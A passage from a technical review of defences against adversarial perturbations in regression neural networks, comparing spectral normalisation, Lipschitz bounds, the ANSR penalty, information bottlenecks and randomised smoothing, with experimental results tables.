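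The flight results suggest that this may have happened. If the clean error for an input stays the same and its fooling error falls by 27%, its SMAPE can fall by at most 27%, but the average SMAPE for the flights fell by 42%. Either the normalised network was less accurate on clean data, or normalisation helped most on flights that the standard network had already predicted well, which weigh heavily in SMAPE. The published averages do not show which. The other three datasets show no such discrepancy.

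The strength of the attack is also an open question. The Jacobian attack takes only one step. Gupta and colleagues got a marginal gain from refining it with projected gradient steps, but they give no figures for that gain and do not report an iterated attack on the normalised networks. One result weakly suggests that a single step can miss a stronger perturbation. When they attacked only 8 of the 11 wine inputs of the standard network, the fooling error was 0.22, slightly higher than the 0.21 from attacking all 11. An attacker who can change every input can leave three of them alone, so with the same budget the full attack should have done at least as well.

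The experiments also tested the normalised networks only against Euclidean attacks. On the standard flight network, a maximum-norm attack with a budget of 0.2 produced a fooling error of 0.045, almost twice the Euclidean figure. It is unknown how much normalisation would have helped against that attack.

### Sensitivity to each input

The 2022 follow-up fills in some of this missing information. It reports clean errors and estimated Lipschitz constants, and measures the network's sensitivity to each input separately. An input's partial Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change when only that input changes. For the function 3x₁ + x₂ from the earlier two-layer example, the partial constants are 3 and 1, while the overall constant is √10. The team used semidefinite programming to estimate these constants for a network. This optimisation method handles the layers jointly and gives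 a tighter upper limit than the product bound.

They first tested spectral normalisation on synthetic data for which they could calculate the true Lipschitz constant. They generated 5,000 examples from a quadratic function of three inputs, then trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units. In the simplest of three versions, the function's true constant over the range of the data was 141.4. The standard network had an estimated constant of 315.3, more than twice as high. With spectral normalisation, the estimate was 141.2, because they had adjusted the target to match the known value.

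The partial constants are more informative, because the team had not tuned the target to match them.

| Input | True function | Standard network | Normalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |

The true function hardly responds to the first input, but the standard network could respond to it strongly. Normalisation removed nearly all of this excess sensitivity, which an attacker could exploit. However, the normalised network's Lipschitz constant for the second input is below the true value, so the network cannot reproduce the function where it is steepest in that direction. The network is also still too sensitive to the third input. A single limit for the whole network controls the total sensitivity, but training determines how it is divided among the inputs. The normalised mean absolute error nearly doubled, from 0.005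 to 0.009, though the increase is small in absolute terms.

The results on real data were more favourable. Each cell in the following table shows the estimated Lipschitz constant, followed by the mean absolute error on clean test data.

| Dataset | Standard training | Spectral normalisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.66; 0.007 | 0.25; 0.0066 | 0.37; 0.0068 |
| Car fuel economy | 2.75; 0.05 | 0.76; 0.04 | 1.84; 0.042 |
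| Boston house prices | 18.56; 2.45 | 8.06; 2.96 | 16.50; 2.35 |
| Flights | 45.46; 496 s | 16.62; 479 s | 34.26; 495 s |

Spectral normalisation cut the estimated constant by 57% to 72%. The clean error fell on three datasets, but the error for Boston house prices rose by 21%. The Boston network also predicts the local pupil-teacher ratio, and its error on that ratio fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.35. The fuel economy and Boston datasets have only 398 and 506 rows, a fifth of them for testing, and the follow-up gives a single figure for each network, so chance could account for much of the difference on these two datasets.

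The flight result deserves more weight because its test set of about 740,000 flights makes the sampling error tiny, although another training run might give a somewhat different network. The estimated constant fell by 63% and the predictions became slightly more accurate. This is the best evidence in either study that a designer can limit a realistic regression model without losing accuracy. It also weakens the suspicion that normalisation harmed the flight model in the 2021 experiment, but the two experiments may have used different targets and training settings.

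Noise may explain why clean error rose in all three synthetic tests but usually fell on the real data. A limit on the slope can stop a network from fitting the noise in real data. The synthetic outputs followed an exact formula, without noise, so the limit could only make the fit worse.

However, the follow-up reports these networks' clean errors but did not measure how far attacks could move their outputs. The 2021 experiment reports fooling errors, but not the normalised networks' clean errors. The follow-up's guarantees are also fairly wide. For the power plant, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the normalised network's output by at most 0.025, which is almost four times the network's typical error if the constant and the clean error use the same scale.

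The team also compared spectral normalisation with adversarial training. In each pass through the training data, they used the Jacobian to generate the worst perturbation they could find for each example, then added the perturbed examples to the training set. For the flight data, they perturbed only the five most sensitive inputs. They concluded that adversarial training was less effective overall. Their figures support this if the goal is a low Lipschitz constant, but this measure favours the method that constrains the constant directly. Adversarial training is designed to reduce errors near the training examples and does not directly flatten the model elsewhere. A fair comparison would measure how both networks perform under attack. Adversarial training also gave the lowest error on Boston house prices.

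The partial constants also show which inputs an attacker would most want to falsify. In the flight model, these were the distance and the initial time estimate. The team found this plausible, since separation rules prevent aircraft from simply speeding up to compensate for a longer route. A good model should therefore keep some of the remaining sensitivity, and the operator may do better to protect those two data sources than to lower L further.

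### Object detection and drone control

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. Naming is classification, but predicting the box's coordinates is regression, because they are real numbers. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, constrained a common detector called SSD and attacked its box predictions with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. They report both the results of this iterated attack and the clean performance, which the tabular experiments never do for the same constrained network.

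The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if the label is right and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes covers at least half of their combined area. The looser variant in the table multiplies the output of each convolutional layer by a scaling factor, which raises the Lipschitz constant and gives the network more freedom. Each cell shows the clean score followed by the score under the box attack.

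| Dataset | Euclidean budget | Standard SSD | Looser variant | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) | 3 | 78.7; 2.6 | 65.1; 16.4 | 56.6; 33.2 |
| Road scenes (KITTI) | 1 | 79.8; 27.5 | 80.0; 63.8 | 76.8; 70.4 |
| Airport runways (LARD) | 1 | 95.1; 1.6 | 95.4; 15.4 | 94.8; 20.3 |

A perturbation of length 3 spread evenly over a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels changes each value by about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between one and two of the 256 brightness levels. Perturbations this small were enough to ruin the standard detector. On road scenes, LipSSD kept most of its score under attack and lost only 3 points on clean images. On everyday photographs, it lost 22 points on clean images. On runways, it remained badly vulnerable, though it did far better than the standard detector.

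These results support limiting sensitivity in general more than they support spectral normalisation of regression models. LipSSD uses orthonormal layers, which keep all the singular values close to 1 instead of limiting only the largest. More importantly, Lébé and colleagues did not constrain the part that predicts the box coordinates, because they consider it an open question how well Lipschitz networks can represent regression functions. The constrained layers feed that part, which probably explains the improvement, but the box coordinates have no Lipschitz target. The score also doesn't show how far the boxes moved, since a box can shift noticeably and still overlap the true one enough to count as correct.

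Lébé and colleagues know of only one earlier constrained detector, built in 2020 for use at sea. It used plain spectral normalisation, but its designers tested it on random noise and blur instead of deliberate attacks.

The comparison with adversarial training also differed from the one on tabular data. On everyday photographs with a budget of 5, the looser variant scored only 7.2 under the box attack. A standard detector adversarially trained on that attack and one other scored 33.3, with almost the same clean score. Combining the two defences gave 31.9 under the box attack but did better against attacks not used in training. When the attacker tried to make the detector mislabel objects, for example, the combination scored 53.7 and adversarial training alone 38.4. A constraint on sensitivity can therefore add protection against attacks left out of training, even where adversarial training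 is much stronger against the attacks it includes.

The drone controller built by Shi and colleagues comes closest to the engineering ideal of a bound set by the application. Its network predicts aerodynamic forces that depend on the motor speeds, so the controller calculates those speeds by repeated substitution, which is guaranteed to converge only if L is small enough.

The constant also enters their proof that the drone stays close to its planned path. The proof shows that a combined measure of the errors in position and velocity eventually shrinks to at most

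e / (k − Lρ)

where e is the network's largest prediction error, k describes how strongly the controller corrects deviations, and ρ limits how quickly the motor commands change relative to the tracking error. The result holds only if k is greater than Lρ. Lowering L makes the denominator larger and the guarantee tighter, but if L is too low for the network to represent the real forces, e rises and the guarantee gets worse. The best target therefore depends on the physical system and can't simply be as low as possible.

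In flight tests, the controller reduced the height error on landing from 0.13 metres to zero and the sideways drift by up to 90%. When the drone flew across a table, the height error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. The baseline was a conventional controller with no learned model, so the improvement shows the value of predicting the aerodynamic forces but not how much normalisation contributed. The aim was stability, and the input changes in the proof come from the drone's own motion and motor commands, not from an attacker.

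### How few regression studies there are

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers published up to early 2025, found few attacks on regression models. Of the 61 distinct attacks in those papers, 58 target only classifiers. One of the other three handles both classification and regression, and another is the Jacobian attack by Gupta and colleagues. The third, which Kong and Ge published in 2023, repeats small gradient steps to move a regression output as far as possible within a budget. The normalised tabular networks have not yet been tested against this kind of iterated attack. The review excluded papers mainly about defences, so its count measures attention to regression in general and may miss some tests of normalisation. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning Lipschitz functions, notes that researchers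 typically study adversarial robustness in classifiers, so the imbalance is not confined to tabular data.

Recent regression studies mostly test related methods. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) adds a penalty on the Lipschitz constant to the training objective instead of setting a fixed limit. The method starts from a trained shallow network and solves a simplified problem whose best solution is guaranteed to be no worse on that objective than the starting network. On some real regression datasets, the resulting networks were both more accurate and more robust under attack. Like the flight result, this suggests that lower sensitivity need not reduce accuracy.

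*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes the difficulty of adapting classification methods to regression. The drone's controller is a regression network, so the researchers had to replace the loss function in projected gradient descent and rewrite the parts of adversarial training that assumed separate classes. They then searched for the worst perturbation around each training point, calculated the largest ratio of output change to input change, and trained the network to reduce it. This makes the model less sensitive to perturbations near the training data but sets no limit on its sensitivity elsewhere.

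Two sets of slides from 2024 show interest in the approach among engineers who use neural networks in place of physical simulations. Ducoffe (2024) lists constraints on the weights as one way to make such networks stable, alongside data augmentation and certified training. Novello (2024) compared a standard network with a Lipschitz network at predicting a simulated temperature field. The Lipschitz network's mean squared error was 54% higher, so the favourable clean errors on tabular data may not extend to other problems.

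Other methods can also provide guarantees for regression. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) cites several that use randomised smoothing, which combines predictions from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. A designer who needs a guarantee should therefore compare spectral normalisation with these methods as well as with an undefended network.

*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) analyses the best accuracy that any method could achieve under attack, assuming that the true function is smooth. The unavoidable loss of accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation and on how smooth the function is. When the perturbation is small, the piecewise polynomial method studied in the paper is already optimal with its usual settings, and only stronger attacks require more smoothing. That method is not a neural network, but the result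 supports choosing a Lipschitz target for each problem and attack budget instead of using one default value.

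## The case against one bound for all inputs

A Lipschitz target sets the same limit on a model's slope at every input, but the quantity the model predicts may change quickly at some inputs and slowly at others. One more kilometre from the city centre might cut a house's price sharply at two kilometres out but hardly at all at forty. Nguyen and Raff argued in 2018 that no single limit suits such a function.

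Suppose the true output rises by 5 per unit of input in a steep region and by 0.2 in a flat one. A model needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 5 to follow the steep region. With a constant of 5, the guarantee is only that an attack of length 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5, even in the flat region, where the same change would move the true output by only 0.02. Lowering the constant to 1 reduces the guaranteed limit to 0.1, but the model can no longer follow the steep region. Across one unit of input there, the true output rises by 5 and the model's by at most 1, so the model must be wrong by at least 2 at one end or the other.

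The limit of 0.5 still holds in the flat region, although it is 25 times the change in the true output there. Nguyen and Raff therefore overstate the problem slightly when they conclude that a global constraint protects only the steepest part of the function and fails to bound the safety of the flatter parts. A normalised network may also be much less sensitive in the flat region than the limit allows, because training examples from that region encourage a flat fit. Nguyen and Raff do show that a single bound gives a weak guarantee over much of the input space, but only experiments can show whether attackers can exploit the slack.

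Two papers on topics other than attacks show that designers face this dilemma in practice. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022) fitted networks to geometric shapes and found that small changes in the chosen bound changed the results from too smooth to too rough. A good value is usually unknown in advance, so the designer has to search for it. *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* (2026) trained a regression network to predict the current through a transistor, but with ordinary spectral normalisation the network could not produce the required output. The fix was to scale two of the normalised layers by factors of 2 and 4 and leave the input layer unnormalised. The limit for the whole network is then 8 times whatever norm the input layer reaches, so the network has no Lipschitz target.

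### A penalty with a local allowance

Nguyen and Raff wanted each input x to have its own constant, large where the true function is steep and small where it is flat. They knew of no way to enforce this, so they approximated it with a penalty called adversarial numerical stability regularization (ANSR). It works as follows for each training input xᵢ with label yᵢ.

1. Find the nearest other training input, xᵢ′, and its label yᵢ′.
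2. Set a radius rᵢ = β · ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖, where β is a constant the designer tunes.
3. Sample random perturbations Δ shorter than rᵢ and compute the change in the output, d(Δ) = f(xᵢ + Δ) − f(xᵢ).
4. Ignore the change if it is no larger than the gap between the two labels, and square it otherwise.
5. Average the results over the samples (Nguyen and Raff used 100) and add the average to the training loss with a weight λ.

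The loss for one example is therefore

(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ · average over ‖Δ‖ < rᵢ of { d(Δ)² if |d(Δ)| > |yᵢ − yᵢ′|, otherwise 0 }

The label gap estimates how much the true function changes nearby. If two neighbouring flights landed 3 minutes apart, the model may shift its prediction by up to 3 minutes around either of them without penalty. A 5-minute shift adds 25 to the average, because the formula squares the whole shift and not just the 2-minute excess. Without the allowance for label gaps, the penalty would discourage changes that a good model has to make.

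The estimate is crude. It assumes that both labels are accurate, so a badly recorded landing time widens the allowance. If two neighbours have the same label, the allowance is zero and every change is penalised. The allowance is also the same throughout the ball, so a jump of 3 minutes right next to the training point is not penalised. Nguyen and Raff themselves warn that local constants are hard to estimate for unusual inputs, which have few neighbours.

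### Six regression tasks under attack

The main rival in their experiment was gradient regularisation, which other researchers had developed for classifiers. It starts from the objective of training against the worst perturbation in the budget:

minimise over the weights: the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Replacing the loss near x with its linear approximation makes the inner maximum easy to solve. For a maximum-norm attack, it becomes

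loss(f(x), y) + ε · ‖∇ₓ loss(f(x), y)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With squared error and one output, the added term equals 2ε · |f(x) − y| · ‖∇f(x)‖₁. It penalises every slope, including those the data justify, but it vanishes wherever the model fits a training point exactly, however steep the model is there. ANSR has neither property.

Nguyen and Raff also tried the Pseudo-Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for large mistakes and so reduces the influence of outliers. They included it to check whether ANSR's benefit came merely from handling outliers better.

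The experiments used five public datasets. Boston housing has 506 rows and 13 inputs. The crime data have 2,215 rows and 101 inputs, and the model predicts the number of murders in a community. The CT data have 53,500 rows and 384 inputs, from which the model estimates where along the body a scan was taken. The malware data have 107,856 rows and 482 inputs, and the output is a risk score from 0 to 1. The last dataset comes from a simulated naval engine and has 16 inputs and two outputs, compressor wear and turbine wear, which the experiments treated as separate tasks. Every network had one hidden layer, as wide as the input.

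The attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD with a maximum-norm limit of 0.1 on the standardised inputs. Nguyen and Raff tuned the defences to do well under PGD and retrained each network six times. Each cell below gives the mean squared error on clean data, then under PGD. The engine figures are multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | No defence | ANSR | Gradient regularisation | Pseudo-Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
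| Boston | 14.7; 48.9 | 14.8; 25.0 | 13.2; 37.3 | 14.4; 43.6 |
| Crime | 1,840; 2,010 | 252; 287 | 1,760; 1,910 | 295; 354 |
| CT slices | 94; 522 | 145; 321 | 102; 376 | 96; 545 |
| Malware | 0.067; 0.322 | 0.062; 0.251 | 0.072; 0.157 | 0.066; 0.287 |
| Compressor | 0.34; 17.3 | 0.31; 11.8 | 0.36; 14.2 | 0.35; 14.4 |
| Turbine | 0.14; 13.2 | 0.16; 12.7 | 0.15; 13.3 | 0.13; 15.4 |

ANSR had the lowest error under PGD on five of the six tasks. Boston is the clearest success. In square-root terms, the typical error under attack fell from about $7,000 to $5,000, with almost no change on clean data. On CT slices, ANSR reduced the error under attack substantially, but the clean error rose by about half. The difference on the turbine task is far smaller than the variation between retrainings, so it does not show whether ANSR helped or hurt.

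The largest improvement, a sevenfold reduction in error on the crime data, has little to do with attacks. The undefended model was already very inaccurate, and PGD added only 170 to its error of 1,840. ANSR mostly made the model more accurate. The Pseudo-Huber loss did nearly as well, which suggests that outliers caused the original inaccuracy.

Gradient regularisation did best on malware, with a tuned weight of 2.9, which is 29 times the value recommended in its derivation. However, PGD did less damage to this model than single-step FGSM, which gave an error of 0.169. PGD takes ten steps with the same budget and should do at least as much damage, so it probably got stuck, and the model may be less robust than the results in the table indicate. Combining all three defences on malware nearly removed the effect of the attack, with an error of 0.194 under PGD, but almost tripled the clean error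 to 0.181.

Nguyen and Raff read ANSR's advantage over gradient regularisation as evidence that a regression model needs to be allowed some slope without penalty. The results are consistent with that, but the two methods also differ in how they measure sensitivity and how far from each training point they measure it. A cleaner test would compare ANSR with the same sampled penalty without the allowance. Nguyen and Raff describe that simpler penalty before introducing their own, but report no results for it.

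More importantly for the choice between local and global limits, the experiment did not include spectral normalisation or any other global limit. Nguyen and Raff mention Gouk and colleagues' projection method but dismiss it as inapplicable because of the argument about steep and flat regions. The table therefore shows that ANSR can outperform two other training methods and an undefended model, but not how it compares with a spectrally normalised network.

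### What a sampled penalty cannot promise

ANSR gives up any guarantee in exchange for its flexibility. It checks random perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. In a linear model with 384 equally weighted inputs, the worst perturbation in a maximum-norm ball moves the output about 34 times as far as a typical random one. A model can look stable at all 100 sampled points and still have a damaging direction that none of them is near. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that averaging over the ball may not adequately cover the region where adversarial perturbations lie, but they accept this because the penalty is easy to compute and directly encourages stability.

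ANSR also acts only around training inputs, whereas a deployed model receives new ones. A global bound holds for any input and any method of attack.

Researchers working on generative adversarial networks had the same disagreement. The gradient penalty, one of their methods, penalises slopes that differ from a chosen value at sampled points. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains that this enforces the limit only where the penalty is applied, usually near the data or on lines between data points, while spectral normalisation enforces it everywhere. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) draws the same distinction. It also describes a version that penalises only slopes above 1, which resembles ANSR's allowance but uses the same threshold at every point.

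The two approaches can be combined. A designer could cap the layers' spectral norms loosely enough for the network to follow the steepest part of the function, then add the ANSR penalty to discourage unnecessary slope elsewhere. The cap would still provide a worst-case guarantee. Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination for regression.

Adversarial training, like ANSR, does not guarantee a limit on the effect of a perturbation. It runs an attack during training, whereas ANSR approximates the result with a gradient, but the attack may still miss the worst perturbation. The evidence on regression is mostly the mixed comparisons described earlier.

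### Discarding information the prediction does not need

An information bottleneck reduces sensitivity in a different way. It trains a hidden layer to keep what helps predict the output and to discard the rest of the input. An attacker who changes only discarded information then has no effect. Yu and colleagues designed a version for regression that minimises

D(true outputs; predictions) + β · I(input; hidden layer)

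The first term measures the mismatch between the distributions of true and predicted outputs, given the input. The second measures how much information about the input the hidden layer retains, and β sets the balance between them. Both terms use the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Unlike squared error, the first term also encourages similar predictions for nearby inputs. Yu and colleagues connect this property to the numerical stability that Nguyen and Raff aimed for.

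They compared their method with five other bottleneck methods on six tasks, including house prices, air pollution and age estimation from photographs. Their method had the lowest error in eleven of the twelve tests, all except housing under PGD, where an older bottleneck method had an error of 0.732 against their 0.755. The protection was still limited, since FGSM raised their method's error on the pollution data to 0.278, more than ten times its clean error. The comparison under attack also didn't include a network trained without a bottleneck, so it ranks the bottleneck methods without measuring how much any of them helps.

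Yu and colleagues prove that if the measured information between the input and the hidden layer is small, then the average change in the output under a small maximum-norm attack is also small. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, bounded functions and a large sample. The guarantee covers only the average over inputs, so the output could still change a lot for individual inputs. A safety analyst who needs to know how far a particular prediction could move would need another method.

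### Smoothing as a local guarantee

Randomised smoothing comes closest to the bound that varies between inputs which Nguyen and Raff wanted. It replaces the model f with an average of its outputs over many noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), with each entry of e drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

The outputs on the noisy copies also show how sensitive the model is near x, and the method uses this to calculate a guarantee for that input alone. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a finished model whose weights are unavailable.

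Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, adapted the idea to regression by defining success as an output within a tolerance that the user sets. Suppose at least a share p of the noisy copies give acceptable outputs, and the user requires a share P. The noisy predictions then meet that requirement under any attack up to the Euclidean length

σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and P = 0.8, the result is 0.25 × (2.33 − 0.84) ≈ 0.37. The promise is weaker than a Lipschitz bound, because up to a fifth of the noisy predictions may fall outside the tolerance.

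One extreme output can also shift a plain average by any amount. RS-Reg dealt with this by assuming that outputs are bounded. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, instead discard the highest and lowest fraction α of the outputs before averaging. If 90% of the outputs are acceptable and the method uses 50 copies, discarding 20% at each end raises the probability of an acceptable average to 99%. In tests on a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph, this method lowered the certified median error at every attack size, although some photographs with poor lighting or blocked views got no useful guarantee. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses the median, the extreme case of discarding outputs, to put certified lower and upper limits on a predicted image-quality score.

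These guarantees use only the share of acceptable outputs and ignore the slope. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* adds the slope, and also centres the guarantee on the prediction that the smoothed model actually makes. Let G be the length of the smoothed model's gradient at x, and let C be the variance of the original model's outputs over the noisy copies. An attack of length R can move the smoothed prediction by at most

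R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

The first term is the slope G at this input times the length R of the attack. The second accounts for nonlinearity near the input and is zero if the model is linear there. With σ = 0.5, R = 0.1 and a variance that exceeds σ²G² by 0.01, the limit is 0.023 at a flat input (G = 0.2) and 0.203 at a steep one (G = 2). A single Lipschitz constant for the same function would have to be at least 2, so it would allow a shift of at least 0.2 at both inputs.

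In tests on 100 rotated handwritten digits, this method guaranteed that the predicted angle would move by no more than 10 degrees under attacks up to an average length of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for the version that discards extreme outputs. A normalised network would need a Lipschitz constant of no more than about 48 degrees per unit of input to give the same guarantee at length 0.210. On age estimation with a tolerance of 6 years, the average lengths were 2.152 for this method and 0.817 for the version that discards extreme outputs.

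The guarantees are statistical, because the method estimates C and G from samples and uses an approximation that is exact only with infinitely many samples. When the researchers attacked the 100 digits at one noise level, PGD found perturbations that broke the guarantee for two digits, one at only 0.39 times the certified length. The researchers had expected a failure rate of up to 5%. A product bound has no such failures if the designer computes the norms exactly.

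Smoothing is also slow, since the age test used 5,000 noisy copies of each photograph. Spectral normalisation adds no computation to a prediction because the designer can store the rescaled weights, as *NN-Based FeFET Compact Modeling for SPICE Simulation* notes. Smoothing has the same problem as the product bound with attacks that have a maximum-norm budget. With d inputs, the guaranteed length shrinks by a factor of √d, about 20 for the CT data, as it does when the product bound is converted from Euclidean length.

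Advocates of smoothing often dismiss Lipschitz methods as practical only for small models with accessible weights. This objection is fair for a large image model bought from a supplier, but much less so for a small network that a company trains itself on tabular measurements.

Smoothing can also reduce errors in practice without a certificate. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested it on two models that predict vehicle paths, using 20 noisy copies. An attacker who could shift a car's recorded path by at most 0.25 metres raised one model's average error at roundabouts from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Adding noise to the car's steering and acceleration, in both training and prediction, cut the attacked error to 0.49 metres but tripled the clean error to 0.38. A small amount of noise made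 the other model slightly more accurate on clean roundabout data. In one setting, too much noise more than doubled the first model's attacked error, to 10.6 metres. The amount of noise therefore needs tuning too, and the best value depends on the model and the data.

### The missing comparison

No known published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, compares spectral normalisation with smoothing, an information bottleneck or ANSR by attacking the same regression model under each defence. The object-detection tests described earlier come closest to such a comparison for adversarial training, but they left the part of the model that predicts the coordinates unconstrained. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* compares its guarantees only with those of other smoothing methods.

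*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), the nearest recent result on limiting spectral norms under attack, clipped the spectral norms of the layers in image classifiers and tested them against PGD and one other attack. Clipping only the convolutional layers did not give the expected robustness, because the batch normalisation layers after them grew to compensate. The remedy was to limit each convolution and its batch normalisation together.

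Nguyen and Raff's setup would suit a direct comparison on regression. Their networks have only two weight matrices, so computing the exact spectral norms takes little computation, and an experimenter could tune the Lipschitz target against PGD as Nguyen and Raff tuned ANSR. Boston and CT slices would be the most informative tasks, since ANSR reduced the error under attack on both but raised the clean error on only one. The comparison would also need a Euclidean attack, because a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 on 384 inputs puts the product bound at a disadvantage unrelated to steep and flat regions.

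## How far the layer-by-layer bound overstates real sensitivity

The product bound is exact only if every layer can stretch the same perturbation by its maximum factor. This was impossible in the earlier two-layer example, so the bound was 4.24 while the true Lipschitz constant was 3.16. The gap tends to widen with depth. In one ten-layer regression network, the bound was more than a thousand times the network's steepest slope.

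### Why the largest stretches do not combine

A weight matrix maps the input direction it stretches most to an output direction u. The next matrix stretches some direction v most. Unless u and v coincide, no change in the input is stretched fully by both matrices. The ReLU functions between them pass on changes in active units and block changes in inactive ones. Blocking usually shrinks the change, but it can also turn u closer to v by removing entries where the two have opposite signs. An upper bound must therefore allow for the most harmful combination of active and inactive units.

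Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated that if u and v are random directions in a space with many dimensions, an activation layer passes on at most 1/π of the assumed stretch, or about 32%. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its product bound could be too high by a factor of π⁴ ≈ 97.

This case is extreme because it assumes each matrix stretches one direction far more than all the others. If the second singular value is a tenth of the largest, the formula guarantees only that the share falls to 54% per activation layer. If it is half the largest, the formula guarantees no reduction. Misalignment therefore matters most when a matrix's singular values are very unequal.

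### AutoLip and SeqLip

In a ReLU network, each combination of active and inactive units reduces the network to a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices that inputs can produce. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and one with 100 units has about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two weight matrices, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP. The network in their proof has effectively one output, so the problem is still NP-hard for models that predict a single number.

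"Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks: analysis and efficient estimation" proposes two upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant instead of computing it exactly. One of them, AutoLip, works through the network's operations in order and multiplies or adds their individual Lipschitz constants. It applies to any network whose operations have known constants, and for a plain feedforward network it equals the layer-by-layer product bound.

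SeqLip accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers. It splits the network into one part per activation layer, dividing each inner weight matrix between neighbouring parts by taking the square roots of its singular values. For each part, it searches for the combination of active units that gives the largest spectral norm, then multiplies these norms together. A network with one hidden layer has no inner weight matrix to divide, so SeqLip gives the exact value in the two-layer example, √10 ≈ 3.16.

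Scaman and Virmaux tested both bounds on regression networks with 20 units per hidden layer. They trained the networks with squared error on 15,000 points from a smooth random function of two inputs. With only two inputs, a grid search can come close to the true Lipschitz constant.

| Weight matrices | AutoLip (product bound) | SeqLip | Grid search | AutoLip ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
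| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

On average, each activation layer roughly doubled the overstatement. SeqLip reduced it but was still 144 times too high for the deepest network. Many tabular regression networks have only two to five weight matrices, so the overstatement is smaller, but a factor of 5 or 19 is still large.

SeqLip's exhaustive search is practical only for layers of up to about 20 units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used Greedy SeqLip, which improves the combination step by step and may stop before it finds the worst one. The result can then be lower than the real SeqLip bound and is not guaranteed to be above the true constant, so it is useful as an estimate but should not serve as a certificate. In the ten-layer network, the greedy value was 2,463.36 and the exhaustive one 2,463.44, a trivial difference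 when the true constant is about 17. Nobody can check the error this way for wide layers, because the exhaustive value is not available.

### What the gap means for a designer

The product bound therefore gives a pessimistic certificate. For the network with four weight matrices, it implies that a perturbation of length 0.1 could move the output by up to 3.3, more than three times the standard deviation of the function the network was fitted to. In the grid search, the real worst case was about 0.66. A safety analyst who relied on the product bound might reject a network that meets the requirement.

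The other consequence is that the model is flatter than it needs to be. Spectral normalisation holds the product of the layers' spectral norms at the Lipschitz target L, so if this bound is loose, the network's real Lipschitz constant is below L. If L were 2 and the bound were five times the real constant, the network's steepest slope would be 0.4, and it could not fit a relationship with a slope of 1, even though the target allows one.

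The networks in the table had no limit on their weights, so the gap may be smaller after training with spectral normalisation. When fitting the data requires a steeper function than the network currently gives, aligning the directions that successive layers stretch most reduces the training loss. How closely these directions can align depends on the activation functions and the other singular values.

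### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

Gupta and colleagues made their 2022 estimates with semidefinite programming, which optimises a linear objective while requiring that a certain matrix have no positive eigenvalues. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced this approach for neural networks in 2019 as LipSDP, and Yin and Lesage-Landry set out the version for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

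Suppose the input changes by Δx, which changes the value entering hidden unit j by Δzⱼ and the value leaving it by Δhⱼ. The slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so Δhⱼ lies between 0 and Δzⱼ, and the product Δhⱼ(Δzⱼ − Δhⱼ) cannot be negative. The program looks for the smallest ρ, and a non-negative multiplier λⱼ for each unit, such that

(Δf)² + 2 · Σⱼ λⱼ Δhⱼ(Δzⱼ − Δhⱼ) ≤ ρ · ‖Δx‖²

for every possible Δx and every set of values Δhⱼ, where Δf is the change in the output. Because the sum is never negative for a real ReLU network, (Δf)² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. In the two-layer example, the multipliers 10/9 and 10 give ρ = 10, so the program finds the exact constant. In general the result can still be too high, because the program also considers combinations of changes that the network cannot produce.

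Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a supposedly tighter version with extra terms for pairs of units, but that version is invalid. It assumes that, for any two units in a layer, the product

(Δh₁ − Δh₂) · ((Δz₁ − Δh₁) − (Δz₂ − Δh₂))

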